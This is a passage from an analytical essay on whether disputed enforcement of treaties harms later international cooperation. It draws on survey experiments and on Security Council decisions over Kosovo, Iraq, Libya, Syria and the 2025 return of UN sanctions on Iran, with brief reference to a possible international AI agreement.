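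The 308 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because an agreement that starts with five members needs only fifteen more to grow by 300 percent, while one that starts with nearly every state can hardly grow at all. Seven agreements is also a very small sample, and Downs calls his measure of depth crude. He also warns that in areas such as security, an agreement that starts small can be nearly worthless if it leaves out the most reluctant states. An AI agreement without China or the United States could well have that problem.

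A bigger limitation for the question of disputed enforcement is that Downs counted penalties written into treaties, whether or not anyone had ever imposed them. Counting actual punishments would not have helped much because, as he points out, a low count could mean either that the threat of punishment works or that enforcement doesn't matter. He also uses an economist's definition of enforcement, which includes any threat that outweighs the gains from cheating. He writes that under this definition legitimacy under international law "is rarely an issue", but it is usually the main issue in a disputed enforcement action.

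Real treaties are also hard to compare because governments choose which ones to enforce. A treaty with penalties may attract fewer members because of the penalties or because it demands more. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They recruited 95 members of the American policy elite with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials. Each considered a hypothetical trade agreement. The researchers independently varied the risk that the United States would fail to comply and whether the agreement had a formal enforcement mechanism.

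Respondents were significantly less willing to join when they faced a 50 percent chance that their own country would default. The enforcement mechanism did not make them less willing. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that enforcement itself drives governments away, because these respondents had made or influenced real policy. But they were considering penalties that their country would have deserved. The experiment didn't test how a government would react if it expected to comply but feared punishment anyway. Officials from a country less able to resist unfair penalties might also have answered differently.

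Mild enforcement can increase support for an agreement. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2021) reports survey experiments on the Paris climate agreement, which relies on social pressure. Foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of compliance. Sanctions and air strikes are much harsher, so they may not have the same effect.

### Surveys on whether mistrust crosses subjects

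*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* comes closest to testing how far a reputation earned under one agreement carries over to a different kind of agreement. The 2019 study surveyed 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in late 2016. Respondents read that South Korea had promised the United States, in a security treaty, not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent organisation had found South Korea in breach over its treatment of captured North Korean agents, while others read that it had found South Korea in compliance. In the scenario, the two countries were now considering a new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime.

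Americans who read about the breach rated South Korea's chances of keeping the new agreement 23.3 percentage points lower than those who read about compliance. South Koreans were instead asked what they thought Americans would expect, and their ratings were 12.6 points lower after a breach. A breach concerning prisoners therefore reduced trust in an agreement on artefacts, though both subjects belong to the laws of war.

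The study then varied the subject of the new agreement while keeping the breach the same. Americans were 4.7 points more optimistic about an agreement on artefacts than about another on prisoners, and a further 10 points more optimistic about one on trade tariffs. South Koreans expected Americans to be 5.9 points more optimistic about artefacts than about prisoners, but their expectations for artefacts and tariffs did not differ significantly. They apparently overestimated how far the damage to their country's reputation would spread to other subjects. If governments make the same mistake, they may hold back from enforcing an agreement for fear of losing cooperation on subjects that their partners regard as separate.

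However, no respondents considered a tariff agreement after reading that South Korea had complied, so the study can't show how much mistrust spread to trade. Americans may have been more optimistic about tariffs because they thought a tariff agreement was easier to keep. The study collected written explanations to check this, and found that Americans more often said the subjects were unrelated. That helps, but people's explanations of their own answers are weaker evidence than a comparison group would have provided.

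Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, tests more directly whether a country's record of keeping promises on security affects support for trade agreements with it. She surveyed 4,181 people in China and the United States in November 2020. In one experiment, respondents chose between two proposed trade agreements whose features she varied, including whether the partner had kept or broken its promises on several subjects. If a feature made no difference, respondents would choose proposals with it about 50 percent of the time.

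| Subject of the earlier promises | Americans: broken | Americans: kept | Chinese: broken | Chinese: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 44% | 58% | 38% | 63% |
| Military affairs | 45% | 55% | 45% | 56% |
| Human rights | 45% | 54% | 45% | 56% |

*Approximate share of times respondents chose a proposal, from Schweinberger.*

Broken military promises made a trade agreement less attractive to both American and Chinese respondents. Among Americans, the effect was not much smaller than that of broken trade promises. Broken promises about culture and the environment had no significant effect on Americans and smaller effects on Chinese respondents. This fits Downs and Jones's suspicion that security has unusually close ties to other subjects. But respondents had to pick one of the two agreements, so the percentages measure which one they preferred, not how many would have rejected both.

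In a separate experiment, Schweinberger varied the trading partner. When the partner had broken earlier trade promises, Americans' support for a new agreement did not differ significantly between an ally, an adversary and China. If that result extends to enforcement, an enforcer that breaks a promise can't count on its allies to overlook it.

More recent work suggests why some subjects are more closely connected than others. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that even a leader's domestic choices can shape expectations about an international crisis, provided the stakes are similar. They also tested the theory with survey experiments. Their condition resembles Downs and Jones's requirement that similar pressures affect both agreements.

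All these experiments measure opinions, and a government can sign an agreement that its public dislikes. They also present the breach as a fact or an authoritative finding. In a disputed enforcement action, the enforcer denies any breach, and Morse and Pratt's experiments showed that some denials of this kind make people less willing to punish. A survey on disputed enforcement would need to give respondents both sides' accounts and would probably find a smaller effect.

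### The missing study and the missing agreements

No study appears to measure the effect of disputed enforcement directly. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) comes close by discussing states that left treaties after losing investment cases and states that left the International Criminal Court. But a state that loses a case is the accused party, so its exit doesn't show how a third power would respond.

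Schmidt's method could in principle be adapted to disputed enforcement. Researchers would list enforcement actions, record which major powers rejected each one as unlawful, and compare those powers' later agreements with the enforcer to those of similar states that had not objected. This comparison would be less reliable than Schmidt's because states choose whether to object, and the enforcer's rivals are more likely to do so. The states in his data had joined their treaties before anyone left, so their membership was not a reaction to the exit. There are also few major powers, and hardly any are alike.

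Even a careful study of this kind would miss negotiations that never start, a problem Fearon warned about. Suppose governments would have negotiated ten AI agreements, but after a disputed air strike, diplomats abandon the six with inspections or penalties before drafting them. Every government signs the other four, which provide for dialogues and shared research. The record would then show four proposals and four successes, although the strike prevented the six agreements that mattered most.

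Schmidt's comparison would also miss treaties that were never concluded, because they are absent from the ratifications of members and non-members alike and so don't affect the difference between them. Downs's fifty agreements had all been concluded, so his sample excluded any that failed because states feared the penalties. Experiments avoid this problem by giving respondents a ready-made agreement, but for the same reason they can't show whether a government would have proposed it. To find abandoned proposals, researchers need drafts, diplomatic records and interviews from particular disputes.

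## Did Kosovo, Iraq and Libya change later Security Council decisions?

The Security Council's records partly solve the problem of abandoned proposals, because when a permanent member vetoes a draft, they preserve the text, the votes and the speeches in which governments explained their votes. Western governments used force in Kosovo in 1999, in Iraq in 2003 and in Libya in 2011, and each time Russia and China said that those governments had no mandate or had gone beyond it. Within months of each intervention, the Council had to decide other matters.

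### Kosovo and Iraq

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The UN Security Council had called the crisis a threat to peace but had not authorised force. Britain argued that states may, as an exceptional measure, use force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. Russia and China replied that the UN Charter contains no such exception. On 26 March, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed resolution demanding an end to the bombing.

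Eleven weeks later, the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by fourteen votes to none. It put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international force with a large NATO contingent. China abstained rather than vetoing it, although American bombs had hit its embassy in Belgrade a month earlier. The mandate ran for an initial year and then continued until the Council decided otherwise, so Russia could not end it without American, British and French consent. Russia voted for these generous terms even though it had just accused NATO of aggression. NATO troops were about to enter Kosovo anyway, and the resolution at least gave the UN control of the administration and opened the way for Russian troops to take part.

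In September 1999 the Council voted unanimously to let an Australian-led force use "all necessary measures", its usual wording for authorising military force, in East Timor. Indonesia, which controlled the territory, had consented under heavy pressure, so the objection about sovereignty did not arise. Still, Russia and China were willing to authorise a Western-led force three months after the Kosovo war ended.

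The legal case for war in Iraq was more complicated. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 1991 it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. In November 2002 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a final opportunity to comply. The United States and Britain argued that further breaches revived the 1990 authorisation to use force. Russia, France and China replied that only the Council could decide the ceasefire had ended.

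Negotiations on Resolution 1441 took eight weeks, largely because France, Russia and China wanted no wording that would trigger war automatically. The American ambassador assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers". In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a second resolution for lack of support, and the invasion of Iraq went ahead.

In May 2003 the Council lifted most sanctions on Iraq and recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with fourteen votes in favour and Syria absent. In October it unanimously authorised a multinational force under American command, with a review within a year and a mandate that would expire once Iraq had completed its political transition. The governments that had opposed the invasion gave the invaders a mandate within seven months of it. They had little to gain from refusing, since the troops were already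 in Iraq and the vote did not oblige them to contribute any of their own.

### Narrower wording after Iraq

If the Iraq war changed the Council's later decisions, the change should appear in its resolutions on weapons of mass destruction, since those weapons were the reason for the war. The Council adopted three important resolutions on the subject in the next four years, all unanimously.

In Resolution 1540, of April 2004, the Council required every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Russia co-sponsored it. The Council acted under Chapter VII, and several governments worried that someone might later cite this as permission to use force. Britain's ambassador told them that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. At China's request, the sponsors also removed a reference to interdicting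 shipments. The final text legally bound every UN member but gave nobody authority to punish a state that failed to comply.

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. The preamble cites Chapter VII and specifies that the measures fall under Article 41, which covers steps short of force. A later paragraph states that "further decisions will be required" if additional measures prove necessary. Despite these limits, China said it did not approve of the resolution's provision for inspecting North Korean cargo, although it had voted for the resolution.

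The Council used much the same wording against Iran that December in Resolution 1737, which created the sanctions committee that Western governments sought to revive after snapback. It acted under Article 41 and said that if Iran failed to comply, it would adopt further measures under the same article, which would again require further decisions. This wording made it hard to argue that a later Iranian breach revived an authority to bomb.

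Russia and China clearly narrowed their terms rather than refusing, but it is harder to show that Iraq was the reason. In March 2005, two years after the invasion, the Council imposed sanctions over the war in Darfur, Sudan, under Chapter VII without limiting them to Article 41. Russia and China abstained, but they would presumably have insisted on the limit if Iraq had made them wary of every mandate. They did insist on it in the two cases that most resembled Iraq, where the United States accused a hostile government of seeking nuclear weapons and had not ruled out an attack. Downs and Jones's condition about similar pressures would predict this.

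However, China already had reason to protect North Korea, its neighbour and treaty ally, from an American attack, and Russia had commercial and strategic interests in Iran. Both would probably have wanted limits on force even without the invasion of Iraq. The bargaining over Resolution 1441 also shows that Council members were suspicious of stretched mandates before the invasion. The most likely effect of Iraq was that the objectors wanted written assurances instead of oral ones. In 2002 they had accepted an ambassador's word that there were no hidden triggers, but by 2006 they wanted the resolution itself to require another decision.

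The Council kept increasing the pressure on North Korea despite the narrower wording. It adopted several more rounds of sanctions, which kept the reference to Article 41. Russia and China were still voting for them in 2017, long after the Libya intervention and during their dispute with the West over Syria. A government that wanted sanctions lost little by accepting the limit, since it gave up only a legal argument for war.

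### What the Council authorised in Libya

In February 2011 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi sent his forces against protesters. The Council responded on 26 February with Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. All fifteen members voted in favour (UN Security Council, 2011).

By mid-March Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). The Council banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", including Benghazi. It ruled out a foreign occupation force of any kind. States had to tell the Secretary-General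 what they were doing but did not need approval for individual targets.

The resolution allowed protective measures "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, which the American government read as permission to arm the rebels. It also had no end date. Russia or China could have prevented the campaign by vetoing the resolution on 17 March, but once it began, ending the mandate required another resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

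The abstainers foresaw much of this. Russia complained that nobody had answered its questions about who would enforce the resolution and what limits on force would apply. China said it had "serious difficulty" with parts of the text but had let it pass because of the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. India objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information. Brazil thought the measures went well beyond the no-fly zone the Arab League had requested and might do civilians more harm than good. South Africa voted in favour but warned against intervention on the pretext of protecting civilians.

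Garwood-Gowers (2013), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Arab Spring*, attributes the lack of a veto on Libya to an unusual set of circumstances. Gaddafi had openly threatened civilians and was about to take Benghazi. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, which Garwood-Gowers considers the most important factor. Members of Gaddafi's own government, including his ambassador to the UN, had defected and called for action. If Russia or China had used its veto, it would have been held responsible for whatever happened in Benghazi.

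Garwood-Gowers also notes that the Council did not call the situation in Libya unique or exceptional in 2011, and nobody insisted that it do so. The Council had used such wording when it authorised force in Somalia in 1992 and Haiti in 1994, because China and others would not otherwise have let the resolutions pass. The wording did not restrict what troops could do, but it made the resolutions poor precedents.

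### From protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi

American, British and French aircraft began attacking on 19 March, and NATO took command at the end of the month. According to Terry's *The Libya intervention (2011)*, by 31 October NATO had flown more than 26,500 sorties, about 9,700 of them strike missions, and claimed to have destroyed 5,900 military targets. The first strikes enforced the no-fly zone and hit the forces near Benghazi, and later ones helped the rebels advance across the country.

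In April 2011 Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy themselves linked NATO's operations in Libya to regime change. They wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power and that operations must continue as long as he was. Those positions are difficult to separate in practice. Rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, his last stronghold, and he died after rebel fighters captured him.

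Defenders of the campaign argue that "all necessary measures" let the states carrying out the resolution choose the means. In their view, Gaddafi's army was the threat to civilians, so those states had to stop it, which was bound to help the rebels. If civilians could not be safe while he ruled, removing him was a necessary measure. NATO has always maintained that it stayed within the mandate.

Terry rejects this reading. He argues that the Council named Benghazi because it had an actual and imminent attack in mind, so states were not allowed to bomb to prevent a possible later attack. He found no instance of NATO intervening to protect civilians whom the rebels suspected of supporting Gaddafi, although rebel forces also committed serious crimes. He adds that NATO ignored Gaddafi's ceasefire offers.

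The argument about imminence is weaker for Misrata, which government forces besieged and shelled for months, than for Sirte, where the rebels were the attackers. The lack of protection for civilians on the government's side is harder to excuse, because the resolution did not distinguish between civilians by loyalty. According to Garwood-Gowers, most legal writers had concluded by 2013 that NATO overstepped its mandate. A government could reach the same view without being hostile to the West.

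Russia, China, Brazil, India and South Africa raised three main objections to the Libya intervention during 2011. They said the intervening states had gone beyond the mandate by arming rebels and attacking targets unconnected with protecting civilians. They also suspected that protecting civilians had been a pretext for overthrowing a government, and Russia voiced this suspicion most loudly. They thought bombing had displaced negotiation and made the war worse. India's ambassador said in June that Libya had given the responsibility to protect "a bad name".

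In 2005, UN members endorsed the responsibility to protect, the principle that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government manifestly fails to do so, other states are prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case and if necessary by force. The principle created no new legal power to intervene. China feared from the beginning that it would be used as cover for Western intervention. *China and the 'Responsibility to Protect'* (Garwood-Gowers, 2012) shows that China insisted that only the Council could authorize any use of force, so that China could veto it.

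### The case that Libya caused the Syria vetoes

Protests in Syria began in March 2011, the same month as the bombing of Libya, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces killed thousands of people over the following year. Russia and China vetoed three Western-backed resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2012, none of which would have authorised force.

The evidence for a link with Libya is strongest for the first veto of a resolution on Syria, on 4 October 2011. The draft condemned the violence and warned of possible sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that NATO's Libyan operation, Unified Protector, was a model that "could happen in Syria", and that states should exclude such models from global practice for good. Three days later, President Dmitry Medvedev gave a more specific reason. He said that the sponsors had refused to add a Russian provision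 against foreign military interference, and that this could only mean they were not ruling out "a repetition of the Libyan scenario" (*Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria*, The Moscow Times, 2011).

That looks very much like a state that would have accepted narrower terms. Terry goes further and calls the Council's paralysis over Syria a direct consequence of NATO's conduct in Libya. *What a difference a year makes* (Welsh 2012) describes Russia and China as having "buyers' remorse". They had allowed a limited mission that turned into support for regime change, and they resolved, along with sceptics such as Brazil and India, never to let that happen again.

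The next vote came close to testing Medvedev's explanation. In February 2012 the sponsors brought back a draft that expressly ruled out military measures under Article 42. They had also dropped a mention of the Arab League's sanctions and a passage about weapons that Russia regarded as a disguised arms embargo. Britain's ambassador said that the sponsors had "removed every possible excuse", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012). Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the text.

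The February draft on Syria should have passed if fear of another military campaign had been the only obstacle. Churkin raised different objections this time, saying that the text sent a biased signal by demanding more of the government than of the armed opposition, and that the sponsors had ignored Russian amendments on this point. China objected to pressing Syria towards a prejudged result, and neither Russia nor China mentioned Libya.

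Libya may still have mattered. Russia had objected to the overthrow of Libya's government as well as to the bombing, and the February draft supported an Arab League plan under which Assad would hand over power. The sponsors had removed any explicit call for him to step down, but Churkin accused unnamed Council members of seeking regime change from the beginning. If he believed that, a promise not to use force restricted only how Assad could be removed.

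On 19 July 2012 the sponsors tried again with a text under Chapter VII that threatened sanctions unless Syria withdrew its heavy weapons from towns within ten days. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012) reports that Churkin said Russia could not accept a Chapter VII resolution that opened the way to military intervention. Britain called the objection irrational, because the text did not invoke Article 42. The objection does seem legally weak, but it is easier to understand given that Russia had watched lawyers find authority for war in a series of old Iraq resolutions that many governments thought had expired.

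The Council could still agree on measures that did not involve coercion. In April 2012 it had sent up to 300 unarmed observers to Syria, and the day after the July veto it extended their mission for a short period. It said it would consider another renewal only if the use of heavy weapons stopped and violence fell enough for the observers to work, according to the text published by the United Nations. Neither condition was met, and the mission ended in August.

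### Bellamy's reply

Alex Bellamy, a scholar of the responsibility to protect, argued in The Global Observatory that the evidence linking Libya to the Syria vetoes is surprisingly weak. He observed that Russia emphasized Libya after its first veto, left it out after the second, and raised it again with new force after the third. An objection based on principle should be more consistent. China had never mentioned Libya in its formal statements on Syria.

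He then compared Russia with the other critics. Few of them mentioned Libya in the Syria debates, and none of the elected members that had criticised NATO voted against a Syria draft. He asked why the Libyan precedent would matter more to Russia than to India.

| State | Libya, March 2011 | Syria, October 2011 | Syria, February 2012 | Syria, July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Abstained | Vetoed | Vetoed | Vetoed |
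| China | Abstained | Vetoed | Vetoed | Vetoed |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | In favour | In favour |
| Brazil | Abstained | Abstained | Not a member | Not a member |
| South Africa | In favour | Abstained | In favour | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Not a member | Not a member | In favour | Abstained |
| Germany | Abstained | In favour | In favour | In favour |

*How selected states voted on Resolution 1973 and the three vetoed Syria drafts.*

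Bellamy argues that criticizing NATO's campaign in Libya did not commit a state to protecting Assad. He lists Brazil, India and Pakistan as critics that at times supported the vetoed drafts on Syria. He is wrong about Brazil, which abstained in October 2011 and left the Council at the end of that year, but his general point holds. South Africa, another critic, voted for the February 2012 draft.

But the votes also provide some evidence against him. The elected critics gave less support to the more coercive drafts. India and South Africa abstained in October 2011, when the draft hinted at sanctions and the sponsors had refused the clause against intervention. Both voted for the February draft, and India's ambassador noted that it ruled out measures under Article 42. When the sponsors returned to Chapter VII in July, South Africa and Pakistan abstained, and Pakistan complained that this divisive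 issue should have been set aside. India voted in favour but wished Council members had been more flexible.

This pattern is what one would expect if Libya had made these states demand narrower terms, but it does not prove that Libya did, because the drafts differed in other ways. The Arab League had asked for the February resolution, and India, Pakistan and South Africa all gave its request as a reason for their votes. An elected member that expected Russia to veto the resolution, as it did, could also please the Arab League by voting in favour without having to live with the consequences. India's vote in favour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that India would have trusted NATO with a mandate.

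Russia's silence about Libya in February does not establish much either. In the same meeting, the British ambassador said that a minority had argued during negotiations that the text could somehow authorise military intervention. France's ambassador said that others had accused the sponsors for ten months of preparing such an intervention. Evidently the fear had come up repeatedly in private, and once the sponsors had addressed it in the text, Churkin chose to explain his vote on other grounds. He may have sincerely held the fear and then moved on to his next concern, or it may have been a convenient argument all along.

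China's case is more puzzling than Bellamy allows. It said in March 2011 that it had let the Libya resolution pass out of respect for the Arab League and the African Union. Eleven months later the Arab League asked the Council to support its plan for Syria, and China vetoed it, though its direct interests there were much smaller than Russia's. China gave less weight to this second Arab request, and an obvious possible reason is what happened in Libya after the first. China may also simply have followed Russia, to avoid leaving a partner alone and because it expected similar support later.

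Russia's interests in Syria are the main reason to doubt that Libya was decisive. Syria was an ally that bought Russian weapons and gave the Russian navy a base on the Mediterranean, and Russia had nothing comparable in Libya. This also answers Bellamy's question about India, because the same precedent is more alarming to a state that would lose more from a repeat.

Russia and China had also vetoed similar resolutions before Libya. In 2007 they blocked a draft on repression in Myanmar, and in 2008 they blocked sanctions on Zimbabwe after its government attacked the opposition during an election. Neither draft would have authorised force. Given those votes, the abstention on Libya looks more unusual than the Syria vetoes. Garwood-Gowers calls the backlash from Libya a central factor in the deadlock over Syria, but thinks the Council would probably have struggled even without it. Syria was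 a more complicated conflict in which the permanent members had more at stake, and the circumstances that had made the Libya vote easier were absent at first.

A military mandate for Syria would therefore have been unlikely even without the intervention in Libya. If Libya did any damage, it was to weaker measures that might otherwise have passed, such as the warning of October 2011. Medvedev's explanation deserves some weight here, because he named a clause that the sponsors could have added without giving up much. They added it only four months later, when many more people had died and Russia was demanding more.

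### Does citing a principle show that it survived?

Bellamy's remaining argument rests on how often the Council referred to the responsibility to protect. In the 65 months between the 2005 summit and the first Libya resolution, it did so four times, and only twice about a particular country. In the 33 months after Resolution 1973, it adopted ten resolutions that mentioned the principle, on countries including South Sudan, Yemen, Mali and the Central African Republic. The rate rose roughly fivefold, from about 0.7 to 3.6 a year. Perišić (2017), in *Implications of the Conflicts in Libya and Syria*, counts 51 such resolutions by 2017.

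These figures are good evidence that Russia and China did not boycott the phrase, but poor evidence about force. Most of the references concern a government's duty towards its own people, the part of the principle that sceptics always found easiest to accept. Garwood-Gowers points out that even the Libya resolutions mentioned only Libya's responsibility, not that of other states. Welsh notes that the February 2012 draft on Syria did not mention the principle because the subject had become too sensitive. That omission doesn't show up in a count of resolutions that passed.

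A better measure would be what the Council let states do, and it kept authorising force after Libya. In December 2012 it approved an African-led mission to help Mali recover its north from armed Islamist groups, and a year later it approved African and French troops for the Central African Republic. Both votes were unanimous, but the governments of both countries wanted the troops. None of the post-Libya examples in Bellamy's list involves a mandate to fight the government of the country concerned, which is what made Libya controversial.

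By Bellamy's account, Libya was the first time the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. Because the Council had gone more than sixty years without doing this, a few more years without another such mandate is little evidence of a change. Libya may have ended the Council's new willingness to authorise such force, or that willingness may have depended on Gaddafi having almost no friends, and we can't tell which from one case.

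### Brazil's attempted repair

In November 2011 Brazil circulated a proposal called "responsibility while protecting". Brazil accepted that the Council might sometimes have to authorise force to protect civilians, but asked that force be a last resort, proportionate, likely to succeed, and strictly within the mandate. It also asked for better Council procedures for monitoring how states interpret and carry out resolutions.

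The international commission that devised the responsibility to protect in 2001 listed six criteria for military action, including last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects of success. Governments dropped all six from the version they adopted in 2005. Sceptics of intervention had helped to weaken that text, and so gave up limits they could have cited against NATO over Libya in 2011.

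The monitoring procedure was a more useful idea than criteria for starting a war, because the dispute over Libya was about the scope of the mandate. The criteria would not have helped much, since the threat to Benghazi met most of them. In June or July 2011, nobody had the job of judging whether a particular set of strikes still protected civilians. A required monthly report to the Council, or a mandate that expired after ninety days, would have forced NATO to defend its interpretation during the campaign.

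Western governments disliked Brazil's proposal at first, partly because the original text seemed to require states to exhaust every peaceful option in sequence before using force. Brazil softened that part, but its term on the Council had ended and it did not press the matter. The Council never adopted the proposal, but it is still useful evidence of what one critic of the Libya campaign wanted. Brazil had objected to both the Libya resolution and the way it was carried out, and it responded by writing terms on which it could accept the next resolution.

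### Agreement during the quarrel

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. American and Russian negotiators agreed on the outline in Geneva by 14 September, and on 27 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118.

The resolution required Syria, a Russian ally, to declare and eliminate its chemical weapons on a tight timetable and to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to its sites. By June 2014, the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared had left the country. Inspectors later doubted that the declaration was complete, and the Council divided bitterly over who had carried out further chemical attacks.

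Russia agreed to all this after three vetoes on Syria and two years of complaints about Libya, so a grievance over enforcement need not prevent a binding agreement with intrusive verification, even in the same country. But Russia was comparing the resolution with American air strikes, and the threat of unauthorised force made agreement more attractive, as it had in Kosovo. Without that threat, Russia probably would not have offered the same terms.

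The old dispute affected how the agreement dealt with violations. France, Britain and the United States had wanted a resolution under Chapter VII from the start. Instead, they got a promise that the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply or anyone in the country used chemical weapons. Imposing those measures would require another vote, which Russia could veto. The Council had similarly required further decisions over North Korea and Iran in 2006.

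The Council also set a time limit in July 2014, when it unanimously allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. The permission lasted 180 days. The Council then renewed it for a year at a time until 2020, and each renewal gave Russia a new chance to bargain. Resolution 2504 of 2020 cut the crossings from four to two, and the number fell to one later that year. In 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of the last crossing. An expiry date would have let Russia restrain NATO in Libya, but in Syria it also let Russia close an aid operation that most of the Council wanted to keep.

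Both arrangements allowed a single permanent member to block stronger action. In the 2015 Iran deal, negotiators used a "snapback" procedure to let a single permanent member restore UN sanctions even if the others objected.

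## What followed the disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran?

In July 2015, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including Russia and China, voted for Resolution 2231. The resolution endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspections to check them, in return for relief from sanctions. It also ended six earlier resolutions against Iran and set out the snapback procedure for restoring them. Because Russia and China had agreed in advance to the penalty they later rejected, and because it involved no bombing, it should have been among the enforcement actions least open to dispute.

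### How snapback reverses the veto

A government taking part in the nuclear deal starts the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the resolution fails, all six old resolutions apply again when the 30 days run out.

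A vote against continuing sanctions relief helps to bring the sanctions back. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions returning, while Britain, France or the United States could each restore them alone. Sedehi calls this a "reverse veto" in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

Unless the sanctions had already returned, this power would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Snapback took 30 days, so anyone who wanted to use it had to start by mid-September.

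### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first to try to restore the sanctions, notifying the Security Council of Iranian non-performance in August 2020. Donald Trump had withdrawn the country from the nuclear deal in 2018, but his administration argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. The Council's president declined to act, and the UN Secretary-General said the uncertainty prevented him from acting. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost nobody applied them, and Joe Biden's administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

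The three European governments had a better claim, because they had never left the deal. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they wrote that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the limit, and had cut back the IAEA's monitoring. They had offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said Iran had not engaged with the offer.

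Russia and China wanted to postpone the deadline without conditions. Russia's first draft would have extended Resolution 2231 for six months and stopped the Council from considering the matter during that time, which would also have blocked snapback. Russia and China removed that clause after other members objected, but the text still required no concessions from Iran. Slovenia replied that any extension should have precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines, the United Nations reported.

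On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution, submitted by South Korea as Council president, to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted for it and nine against. A proposed six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Each resolution needed nine votes in favour, so both would have failed even without the veto. It is therefore hard to argue that a Western minority used a procedural trick to impose the sanctions.

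### Who was right about the law?

Russia, China and Iran argue that the Europeans skipped required steps in the nuclear deal's complaints procedure, which Sedehi sets out. A commission of the participants considers a complaint for 15 days, their foreign ministers for another 15 and an advisory board for another 15. The commission then has five days to consider the board's opinion. Only a complaint still unresolved after these steps is grounds for going to the UN Security Council.

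These steps take 50 days if followed in full, and the Council's countdown brings the total to 80. The Europeans would have had to begin by the end of July 2025 to finish before the resolution expired. They had opened the procedure in 2020 but never took it through the later stages. They had also used the same argument against Iran when it stopped observing some of its limits in response to the American withdrawal.

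According to the United Nations, Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The snapback paragraph supports Britain's reading, since it does not mention the earlier steps. But the nuclear deal is an annex to the resolution, so reading the two together is not absurd.

The objectors also argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran and going along with American ones. They quote an International Court of Justice opinion on Namibia, which held that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Sedehi notes that the court has generally been reluctant to accept such arguments and thinks the objectors would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith.

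Their remaining argument, which they repeat most often, is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. But under its terms, the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned, so the argument holds only if snapback was invalid for some other reason.

The Europeans seem to have the stronger case on the text of the resolution. RUSI's Dolzikova thought they were fully within their rights, and most Council members have sided with them. But no court or arbitrator was assigned to decide, so the question fell to UN officials. They had stayed out of the dispute in 2020, but in 2025 they put the sanctions list back online. The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council in December that the sanctions had returned, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. Russia asked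 the Secretary-General to take the notice down, arguing that UN staff must not take sides when the Council disagrees.

### A committee that never met

Snapback restored the legal duty to apply sanctions, but it could not make the Security Council administer them. A committee created by Resolution 1737 does that work. All fifteen Council members sit on it, and it needs consensus for every decision, even to adopt an agenda, so any member can block it. Negotiators had ensured that no veto could stop the sanctions from being restored, but Russia and China could still block almost every later step.

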